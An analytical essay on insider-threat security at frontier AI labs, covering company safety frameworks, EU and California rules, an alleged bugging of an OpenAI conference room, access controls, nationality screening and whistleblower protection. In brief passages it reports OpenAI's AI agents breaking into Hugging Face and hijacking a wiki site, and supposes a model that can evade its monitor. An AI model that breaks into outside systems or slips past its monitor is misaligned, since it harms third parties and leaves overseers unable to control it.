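Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard covered models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. At first, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, roughly the employees a capable state has recruited or coerced. On May 14, 2025, the company amended a footnote to also exclude all other state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

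Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have access to systems that process model weights, or can request it. The term is misleading because an engineer with the right permissions qualifies regardless of skill. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who had no such access, but they were the employees least able to steal the weights.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its notice and referred readers to the policy's changelog. Eight days later the company announced that it had activated the ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had lowered its requirements just before it had to meet them. He also pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees had the kind of access that now put them outside the standard.

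The second objection is more serious. If 20 people could reach those systems, Anthropic had made a narrow exception for its hardest problem, but if most of its engineers could, the standard no longer required much protection against insiders.

The exclusion is defensible, since it is very hard to stop someone from misusing access that his job requires, and a company shouldn't promise what it can't do. But Anthropic had already described some measures against these people. In non-binding plans from October 2024, it said that nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access to the weights, and that employees would need a colleague's approval for temporary access. The exclusion narrowed what Anthropic promised, but its controls may not have changed.

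The same plans include the most direct defense against a hidden recorder. Anthropic said it would carry out "Technical Surveillance Countermeasures", which means searching rooms for bugs with special equipment, and would time some searches around particular events or threats. It also planned to restrict access to training techniques as well as weights. Together, these measures would protect conversations, whatever the reason for the searches. Anthropic wrote that many of the listed measures were already in place, but did not specify which ones.

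### What replaced Anthropic's 2025 policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the existing protections for the weapons risk that ASL-3 addressed, so the old standard, with its limits, remains the minimum.

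Anthropic plans to go further once AI can replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress. It says it will reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". Anthropic sets out plans of this kind in a separate roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

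Like other computer monitoring, such logs would miss a hidden recorder. "Everything" here means everything that leaves a digital record.

For the same stage of AI development, Anthropic recommends that every leading company be able to show that "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not get much help in causing a catastrophe. This would mean restricting even the chief executive. It also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level that should stop routine operations by state agencies. These recommendations cover the insiders whom the 2025 footnote excluded, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. They address people who steal a model or misuse one to do terrible harm, not the much smaller problem of an engineer who records a negotiation for a future employer.

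One of Anthropic's firmer promises pulls against need-to-know. The company undertakes to share unredacted reports on its models' risks with at least 200 employees, so that staff can object if the public version is misleading. At the invented rate of one leak a year for every 10,000 people, the chance that at least one of 200 readers leaks in a given year is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

That is about four times the figure for a list of 50. Informed criticism may justify the higher figure, but the company then has to think carefully about what goes into the reports.

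### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind bases its security on how dangerous a model could be. Its framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some protections before a model reaches these levels. The latest version is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17.

That version raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new standard takes RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, roughly the attackers RAND put at level 3. The label suggests Google has adopted some of level 3 without promising all of it, which makes the standard hard to compare with other companies' standards. The same analysis criticises the framework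 for relying on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

The framework's security measures are meant to stop people from taking model weights. They don't cover a conversation in a meeting room unless it helps someone reach the weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm. When a model reaches "High" capability in biology or chemistry, the company has to apply security controls, including least privilege. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, explains this requirement and notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the next threshold, "Critical".

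A trigger of this kind makes sense for weights, since the harm stolen weights can do depends on how dangerous the model is. It makes less sense for meetings, because executives' discussion of a merger or a minister's visit is just as valuable to an eavesdropper when the company's models are harmless.

The newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out in May 2026 and explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe. It promises "adequate cybersecurity protection for models", which does not cover spoken conversations.

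However, companies may take more precautions than published frameworks describe. OpenAI's staff, for example, reportedly found the recorder during a routine room sweep.

### The European code and California's law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to explain how. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code is voluntary, so a company can follow it or show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

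*Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the relevant part of the code, is more specific about insiders than the companies' frameworks are. Companies that sign it must say which attackers they are defending against, and these must include insiders. They should run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably gain, access to unreleased weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. ASIS, a trade body for security professionals, lists insider risk and physical security among the chapter's significant requirements.

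The chapter also calls for companies to restrict entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and to inspect them for unauthorised people or devices. This measure probably does not cover an executive conference room with a table and a television, because it is listed among those for protecting unreleased weights and is meant to keep people away from the machines that hold them. Its wording could otherwise apply, since such a room is surely a sensitive workplace and a recorder hidden in toilet paper is an unauthorised device.

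The chapter calls for companies to use "at least the state of the art" in managing the most serious risks, unless a less advanced method is clearly enough. RAND warns that leaked insights could make dangerous AI easier to build. If companies came to treat RAND's insight levels as normal practice, a regulator could argue that protecting technical discussions had become part of the state of the art. This argument is weak while the chapter's security duties concern unauthorised access to models and their theft, and it would not cover discussions of business or diplomacy.

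California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is binding, but it leaves companies more freedom. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", so the law covers insiders. It doesn't prescribe background checks, limits on access or any other measure against them.

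SB 53's security provision doesn't mention source code, technical secrets or speech. Under the law's reporting rules, theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, and a bugged conference room doesn't fit any of the other categories. SB 53 therefore didn't require OpenAI to report the recorder, though the company went to the FBI.

### The White House orders and accord

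President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that mentions insider risk. The text, in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government early access to their most capable models. The scheme must include suitable "insider-risk" protections for that access, but the order does not ask companies to monitor their own staff.

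The order also declares it US policy to protect intellectual property from "theft by adversaries", and that property could include much of what executives discuss. But this statement of purpose imposes no duty, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models.

On September 29, Trump signed a second order and, with six technology companies, an accord. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order tells federal agencies to use the new name in official communications. The name change includes no measures for companies to take about insiders.

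*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

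All four layers are about what models do, and none mentions employees, offices or meetings. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI the day after someone allegedly installed the recorder in its conference room and the day before staff found it.

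The third layer could increase the number of insiders. An auditor who checks whether a company's controls work needs access to its systems and probably to some of its meetings, and anyone with such access is an insider by CISA's definition. The four layers require the auditor to be independent but don't require the company to vet the people the auditor sends.

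## Does the case show that employee access should be tighter?

The published standards protect model weights far better than meeting rooms, and the alleged bugging gave people a reason to ask for more protection. The court unsealed the complaint on October 13, 2026. A day later, DiMolfetta and Croxton reported in Nextgov, a news site about US government technology, that researchers thought the alleged recording attempt showed why AI companies "need tighter controls on employee access to sensitive information".

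A company can tighten its controls by giving fewer people permission to see something, or by enforcing the permissions it already has with locks, logs and searches. The recorder is much better evidence for enforcing permissions than for reducing them.

On October 14 the public knew about a recorder, some camera footage and some searches. Prosecutors described the dozens of recordings only later. In November they also said that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). The alleged photos support the argument for shorter access lists more than the recorder does, because limiting who can open a file also limits who can easily photograph it.

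### What the argument has to assume

The argument needs four premises:

1. AI companies hold secrets that rivals and foreign governments want.
2. Insiders can reach many of those secrets.
3. The present limits on their access are too loose.
4. Tighter limits would prevent such losses or make them smaller.

If all four are true, tighter limits would help somewhat, but a company would still have to decide whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

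Few people doubt that the secrets are valuable. The Department of Justice accused Linwei Ding of stealing more than 500 confidential files from Google. *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports that prosecutors have also charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to places including Iran. People may have discussed other organizations' secrets in the OpenAI conference room too, since an FBI affidavit quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) mentions "external briefings with government officials and business counterparts" there.

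It is harder to establish how much foreign governments are doing to get such secrets. Bhutia reports in *Espionage Comes For AI* that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast that he was "90 percent" certain that China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon may be right, but his estimate is not evidence, and the judge in Ding's case found too little proof that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The argument does not depend on spies, however, because demand from rivals or an employee's wish to impress a future employer is enough to motivate theft.

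A more awkward objection to tighter access is that the Saudi royal who tried to recruit Alfozan apparently wanted the engineer himself. A government can acquire a lot of know-how by hiring someone, which is generally legal, and restricting access to rooms or files doesn't prevent it. Need-to-know rules still help a little, because they limit what an engineer learns and can take to a new employer.

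Some insiders can reach secrets because they have to work with them. How much they can reach at OpenAI is disputed. Reuters' sources described very broad access to code, while the company replied that it keeps its most sensitive work separate. Alfozan's permissions apparently did not cover the executives' meetings, but he could allegedly get close enough to plant a microphone. A company that considers only permissions will therefore underestimate its exposure, because insiders can also reach information they have no permission to see.

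Whether limits on access are too loose is difficult to judge after a breach, because almost any breach makes them look loose. A company that lets 500 engineers read a project's notes may have sensibly judged that the benefits of sharing them outweigh the harm from an occasional leak. The best evidence against OpenAI's old limits is its decision in August to put many of its engineers on security work. The move was not an admission of failure, since OpenAI also has a reason to look secure if it plans to sell shares to the public, as AsiaOne reports. But it probably would not have moved so many engineers if it thought the old limits were working well.

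Whether tighter limits would reduce losses depends on how the losses happen. The allegations in Alfozan's case are detailed enough to test whether such limits would help.

### Which controls would have mattered

The table rates how much each kind of control could have helped, assuming that all the allegations about the recorder are true and that OpenAI had applied the control well.

| Alleged step | Limits on information | Limits on entry | Detection |
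|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up rooms and calendars | Some help | No help | Little help |
| Searching for executives' travel to Saudi Arabia | Much help | No help | Some help |
| Walking near the room | No help | Some help | Little help |
| Entering the room | No help | Much help | Much help |
| Leaving a recorder | No help | No help once he is inside | Much help |
| Returning to the recorder | No help | Much help | Much help |

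An alert for questions about rooms and calendars would mostly flag people organising meetings, but a company can leave the executive rooms out of its general booking tool and show executives' calendars only as free or busy. These limits would slow a spy down but not stop him. If eight executives are all busy from ten to eleven, they are probably in the same meeting, and an employee can find the room by watching where they go.

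Limiting what information employees could see would have helped most with the alleged search for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Unless Alfozan's work involved that country, he had no need to know which officials were likely to meet its ministers. Leaving executives' travel out of the search tool would have hidden the visits from him, and an alert for such searches might have revealed his interest.

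Hiding the travel plans would have done less to protect the meetings. Someone with AI-generated transcripts, like those Focal News describes, can record everything and search the text later, without knowing in advance which meeting will be important.

A guard could hardly have picked Alfozan out in a busy corridor. Separating the executive rooms from the ordinary ones, as OpenAI now does, would have helped more.

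The reported allegations do not include how he got into the room, and the remedy depends on that. If the door had no lock, OpenAI needed to fit one. If a colleague held the door open, it needed a turnstile or better habits among staff. If his badge opened a room he had no authority to use, it needed to correct the badge's permissions. Only the last case would be excessive access in the usual sense.

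Someone who is already inside can plug in a recorder in seconds, and a lock doesn't stop people who are allowed in, such as a bribed cleaner. Detection therefore matters most at this step, but a technician making an ordinary check of the television's settings might have missed the recorder. *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Alfozan rigged the recorder so that it would not show up in those settings.

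Blocking the television's USB ports would have been a cheap precaution. A USB port supplies power, so a recorder plugged into one may be able to run for weeks. A recorder with a small battery can run only for a short time unless someone keeps coming back to charge it.

A spy who returns to a recording device risks being caught, because somebody may have found it and started watching. A locked door would have kept Alfozan out on October 5, but OpenAI would have had no footage of him checking behind the television. A spy could avoid returning by using a recorder that transmits by radio, although special equipment can detect the signal.

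File permissions matter much more for the alleged uploads and photos than for the recorder. A company can block uploads to personal storage accounts, but it can't easily stop someone from photographing a screen with a phone, and its logs will show only that the person opened the file. The surest protection is to keep the file from people who don't need it. But if Alfozan photographed documents that his job required, even a strict need-to-know rule would have let him open them.

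A rule requiring employees to declare outside interests might have helped earlier than any of these controls. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) says CNBC described Alfozan as a venture partner in a Saudi venture capital firm that lists a member of the royal family as a fellow partner. CNBC reported no accusation against that partner, and holding such a role is not misconduct. But a company that knows about the role can keep the employee away from its dealings with the same country. The detention memo also describes frequent messages with a Saudi royal "throughout 2025 and 2026", so the contact apparently began before OpenAI hired him. The rule would have revealed these ties only if he had answered honestly.

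Closer checks on departing employees would probably have missed him, because he had not resigned. Investigators say they found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on September 13, which listed getting an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. The list looks more like preparation for a move than for two months of paternity leave, though a family might use a long leave to try out a move. OpenAI presumably knew about the leave but had no obvious way of knowing about the list.

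### A rule without a lock

If the U.S. Department of Justice describes OpenAI's rule about the conference room correctly, the rule already excluded Alfozan. The alleged bugging is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of overly broad access.

The researchers could reply that their wording covers locks, which also control access. If they meant that companies should enforce the rules they already have, the case supports them well. But that advice is much less controversial than telling a company to cut thousands of employees off from files they now use.

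They could also reply that OpenAI did give Alfozan a permission that mattered, to walk around outside the room. An office where any employee can walk past the executives' meetings has the same weakness as a repository where any engineer can read about projects unrelated to his work. This is a good argument for dividing up the building, but it doesn't bear on who should be able to read which files.

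Tighter limits on files might even make bugging a conference room more attractive, because someone who can no longer open the documents may try to listen to the people who wrote them. OpenAI had already restricted some of its research documents, although nothing in the allegations suggests that this led anyone to try a microphone. A company that restricts its files should secure its rooms at the same time.

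If the allegations are true, a working lock, a camera and frequent sweeps would have protected the meetings better than letting fewer employees read files. There is still a good argument for restricting access, but it rests mainly on the OpenAI employees' warnings and on thefts of files at other companies.

### Did OpenAI's security work?

The same events can make OpenAI's security look good. Staff found the recorder within about two days, and FBI agents arrested Alfozan eleven days after he allegedly installed it and three days before he was due to fly. Ding, by comparison, stayed at Google for well over a year after his first uploads.

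Cross attributes the discovery to OpenAI's "technical surveillance countermeasures team", whose job is to look for bugs. If the company had such a team in September, it was already taking hidden microphones seriously. But Cross also writes that OpenAI found the recorder with its AI models, whereas the company said it used them to understand the device and trace its origin. The article is therefore weak evidence about how the search worked.

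The main reason to doubt that security worked is the dozens of recordings from throughout September, which prosecutors say were among hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny. The recorder behind the television was in place from about Monday, September 28, to Wednesday, September 30. Leaving out Labor Day, September had 21 working days, so that recorder could have covered only about a seventh of them:

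3 ÷ 21 ≈ 14%

If Alfozan recorded at a steady rate all month, he made about six-sevenths of the recordings before the date OpenAI thinks he installed the device. The device may not have produced any of the files on his computer, unless it could transmit recordings or he copied them before staff found it.

Some of the files could be recordings of meetings he attended, made with a phone in his pocket. Prosecutors say he was absent from "many" of the recorded meetings and had no authority to attend them, but they don't give a number. Whether he attended matters for security, because an access rule doesn't keep someone out of a meeting his manager invited him to.

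If the allegations are true, OpenAI kept one recorder from running for months, which matters a lot, but only after failing to notice weeks of recording by other means. Bhutia wrote in mid-October that Alfozan "may not have been able to secure any information of value". That was a reasonable guess when the public knew of a single encrypted device, but it is much less likely to be right if he had dozens of recordings and had already transcribed some.

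### What one unproven case can support

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Soon after the arrest, his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said that he was "proud" to work at OpenAI, according to Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026). This is only weak evidence of innocence, because most known insiders turned against their employers after joining, and many would also have had a good record until then.

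The defence has a better point about what investigators have not found. According to Bot Mutiny, the defence said in its November motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had assumed "without support" that their investigation was complete. Even if a recording contained trade secrets, it would not show what he meant to do with it.

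The argument for tighter access needs much less proof than the prosecution does. Prosecutors have to prove that Alfozan was responsible for the recorder, but OpenAI should have protected the room better if anyone put a recorder there without permission. If a jury acquits him because it is unsure who did it, the culprit may still work at OpenAI, and the company will have even more reason to restrict access to the room.

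If the search tool showed executives' travel plans to an engineer who didn't need them, it gave too much access, even if the case ends in an acquittal. An acquittal would do more to weaken conclusions about motive, such as the idea that AI companies should worry most about employees with contacts in foreign governments.

Bhutia calls this the first publicly recorded instance of someone "caught spying inside a prominent AI firm". That is too strong while the only charge is eavesdropping, and it leaves out Ding, whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets from Google. Even if the description were right, a first case would not establish that the danger is common. Suppose that ten AI companies each have a 1 in 50 chance per year of a bugging that becomes public. Over five years, the chance of at least one such case is

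1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how easily one company can end up in the news even if the average company would go 50 years without such a case. The other nine companies would be wrong to rebuild their offices because of one headline, but they have good reason to check which badges open their executive rooms, since that takes little effort.

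## What tighter security costs in speed, fairness and outside scrutiny

A company can check which badges open a room with almost no disruption. Other precautions can slow down research, cast suspicion on foreign employees, or stop staff from telling anyone that a model is dangerous.

### Speed

According to AsiaOne, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders can't give up speed for security and that it is "more important to them to move fast than to be secure", though he did not say they are right.

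A letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on October 29 gives some support to his description. Months before OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers took this exchange from a New York Times report, so it is second-hand evidence.

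Still, "can't" is too strong. In August OpenAI moved many of its engineers to security work, and according to the lawmakers it had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI gave up some speed in both cases. DePue left in April, so he may have been describing OpenAI as it was then.

Compartments slow research mainly when a problem crosses several teams. Suppose a training run keeps failing and an engineer doesn't know whether the cause is the data, the code, the network or the chips. She might find the fault in an afternoon if she can read all four teams' logs, but if she needs separate approval for each team's logs and each approval takes a day, she could spend most of the week waiting while expensive chips stand idle. Two teams may also run the same failed experiment because neither can see the other's results.

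Waiting for approvals matters more as AI agents take over the work. If a project needs 20 days of human work and four days of approvals, the approvals take up a sixth of the total time. If agents do the same work in four days, the approvals take up half.

People who want tighter controls can reply that a stolen lead is also lost time. Suppose that strict compartments slow a company's research by 5%, or about 18 days a year, and that a serious theft would hand a rival four months of progress. The compartments then protect the company's lead only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than

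18 ÷ 120 = 15 percentage points

If the chance was only 10% to begin with, even perfect compartments would not be worth the delay. But if compartments slow research by 1%, they are worth it if they cut the chance by about three percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the reply seems to work well for controls that slow research only slightly and badly for those that slow it a lot.

The calculation leaves out the fact that a slower company loses ground to all its rivals, whereas a thief usually helps only one of them. But it also leaves out the harm a thief could do to people with no stake in the race by running a stolen model without safeguards. A company that counts only its own lead will therefore spend too little on protecting its weights.

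Many researchers would not count slower progress as a loss. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But compartments would be a poor way to slow down, because they also hold back safety research. A researcher studying why a new model has become harder to monitor needs details of how other teams trained it.

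Protecting a conference room involves a much smaller trade-off. *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the recorder at OpenAI as a $14 hobbyist device. Cheap precautions would make such a device much less useful, and hardly any researchers need to enter the executives' room to do their jobs.

### Nationality and conduct

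Alfozan was one of the few Saudis working in Silicon Valley and perhaps the only one at OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report that Dellinger cites. If the allegations are true, a rule against hiring Saudis would have prevented the bugging and excluded perhaps only one engineer.

But the rule seems to do little harm only because everyone now knows which nationality to exclude. In July 2025, OpenAI would have had to exclude people from every country whose government might want its secrets, including China, where many AI researchers in the United States come from.

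Nationality is also a very weak predictor of whether an individual will steal. Suppose that a company has 1,500 employees who are foreign nationals, and that both of its two thieves are among them. Then 1,498 of the 1,500, or 99.9%, are innocent. Now suppose that 40 employees have paid roles at outside AI ventures, and that one of the thieves is among them. An employee in this group is almost 20 times as likely to be a thief as a foreign national is. A nationality rule also misses citizens, who have committed plenty of espionage.

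US law forbids most nationality screening. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin in hiring, pay or dismissal. A separate provision of immigration law stops employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires citizenship. OpenAI therefore could not lawfully have rejected Alfozan for being Saudi, and probably could not have rejected him for not yet being a citizen.

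Export controls require companies to treat some foreign staff differently. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The company may need a government licence first, depending on the technology and the country.

The rule does not apply to permanent residents, so it gave OpenAI no reason to restrict Alfozan. A Saudi colleague on a temporary work visa might have needed a licence to see the same file. Companies therefore have to know which of their files contain controlled technology and which employees the rule covers. They can't use the rule to justify advertising jobs for citizens only, and the Justice Department has penalised employers that did so.

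A company can instead screen employees by conduct and conflicts of interest. It can check whether an employee has a second job, or a stake in a company that wants to hire her colleagues, whether a foreign official has asked about her work, and whether she is looking up deals she has no part in. An American engineer who advises a Saudi investment firm has the same conflict as a Saudi engineer who does, and the company can ask both to declare it.

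These rules can still screen employees by nationality indirectly. If a company makes employees report every foreign contact, someone born in Riyadh has to report her mother, while a colleague born in Ohio may have nothing to report. A fairer rule would cover only contacts who ask about confidential work or offer money, a job or favours. It would still cover the royal's alleged attempts to recruit Alfozan.

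The rules also have to apply to executives. According to Dellinger, OpenAI reportedly explored an investment from Saudi Arabia, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has kept up a relationship with the Saudi crown prince. Anthropic has ruled out Saudi investors, but xAI took $3 billion this year from Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. An xAI engineer who talks to Humain may be doing his job. A company needs to know about such contacts and have someone other than the person involved judge them.

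Dellinger expected the arrest to complicate relations between Saudi Arabia and Silicon Valley, though he wrote a day after the court unsealed the complaint and was mostly discussing investment. The few Saudis in the industry are easy for their colleagues to identify, so suspicion could fall on them quickly. That would be unfair and would weaken security, because an employee who expects suspicion is less likely to tell her employer that a foreign official has approached her.

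### Three dismissed safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the week that its staff found the recorder. There is no known connection between the two events. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. METR evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

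Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for ordinary privacy, but they also leave both sides without a record that might settle the matter.

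Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. If this is right, OpenAI broke the rule of least privilege before she did, and fired her even though she had asked it to follow the rule.

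OpenAI rejects their account. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Such details could help an attacker, so a company would have good reason to protect them even from well-meaning researchers.

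The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about the rules themselves. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers write that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak followed them as they stood then. The written policies from August, with their dates, would do much to settle this. OpenAI has given no specifics in public, perhaps to protect its secrets or the former employees' privacy. Korbak says it also gave him nothing in writing, which neither reason explains.

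Whoever is right, the dismissals could frighten other staff. Employees who don't know exactly what the three were dismissed for can't tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid outside safety groups altogether. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such groups. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

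Outside scrutiny matters because companies do not always disclose bad news themselves. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but did not disclose it until independent researchers did. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

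### What the law protects

Even if the three acted purely out of concern for safety, the law probably did not protect them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that California law protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. METR and Redwood Research are private third parties. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, though he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire anyone.

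That limit exists because a government office can keep a secret and act on it. If a law protected disclosure to any outside group, a court would have to decide which groups counted, and a rival could set up its own.

SB 53, California's AI law, adds protection for people who report dangers from advanced models. But it covers a safety disclosure only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may leave out a product engineer who happens to find a problem.

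No federal law specifically protects AI employees who report dangers. Private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a model may be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. Federal trade-secret law has a similar gap. Someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer has immunity only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

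Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit, was still campaigning for Congress to pass the original bill.

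Companies can also silence people with contracts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Such a promise protects security much less than an ordinary confidentiality agreement does, because a former employee can criticise a company without revealing secrets.

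### A reporting channel that keeps secrets

Need-to-know rules conflict with whistleblowing less than they seem to. Someone whose job is to investigate safety reports needs to know what is in them, so a company can give that person access without weakening the rules. The company has to choose these investigators before anyone has something to report, and they should not be managers responsible for a launch. The two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in took their concern to executives who wanted to ship on time.

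Suppose an engineer learns that a model can evade its monitor. She can tell the recipient of her report what worries her and where the test results are, without copying or sending them. He then opens them from his own account, which leaves a log. Adding five such recipients to a list of 50 readers raises the yearly chance of a leak from 0.50% to 0.55%, at the earlier invented rate of one leak per 10,000 people.

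The engineer's name needs as much protection as the test results. If the security team can search everyone's messages, as OpenAI reportedly can, the company has to exclude the reporting channel from that search. Otherwise employees will assume that making a report will harm them.

An employee who reports unsafe practices needs somewhere else to go if the recipient ignores her. New York's attorney general runs a confidential portal where AI workers can report such practices anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). If she tells officials what to look for, they can demand the documents, so she can report the problem without taking any files.

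A reporting channel of this kind would not protect someone who secretly records dozens of meetings and keeps the transcripts at home, because that person has reported nothing. When someone does make a report, the protection need not extend to unrelated files they copied at the same time.

Outside evaluators need a separate arrangement because they have to discuss problems with staff before anyone has a formal complaint. On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. A company can name the evaluators, bind them to confidentiality and list the subjects its staff may discuss with them. Someone in Korbak's position could then check the list before a call instead of finding out afterwards that he had said too much.

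None of this helps if too few people can see a problem in the first place. Suppose each person who reads a model's test results has a 1 in 50 chance of spotting a dangerous flaw. With ten readers, the chance that at least one of them spots it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

With 200 readers it is about 98%, which makes Anthropic's promise to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees easier to defend than it first appears. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers, by the same formula.
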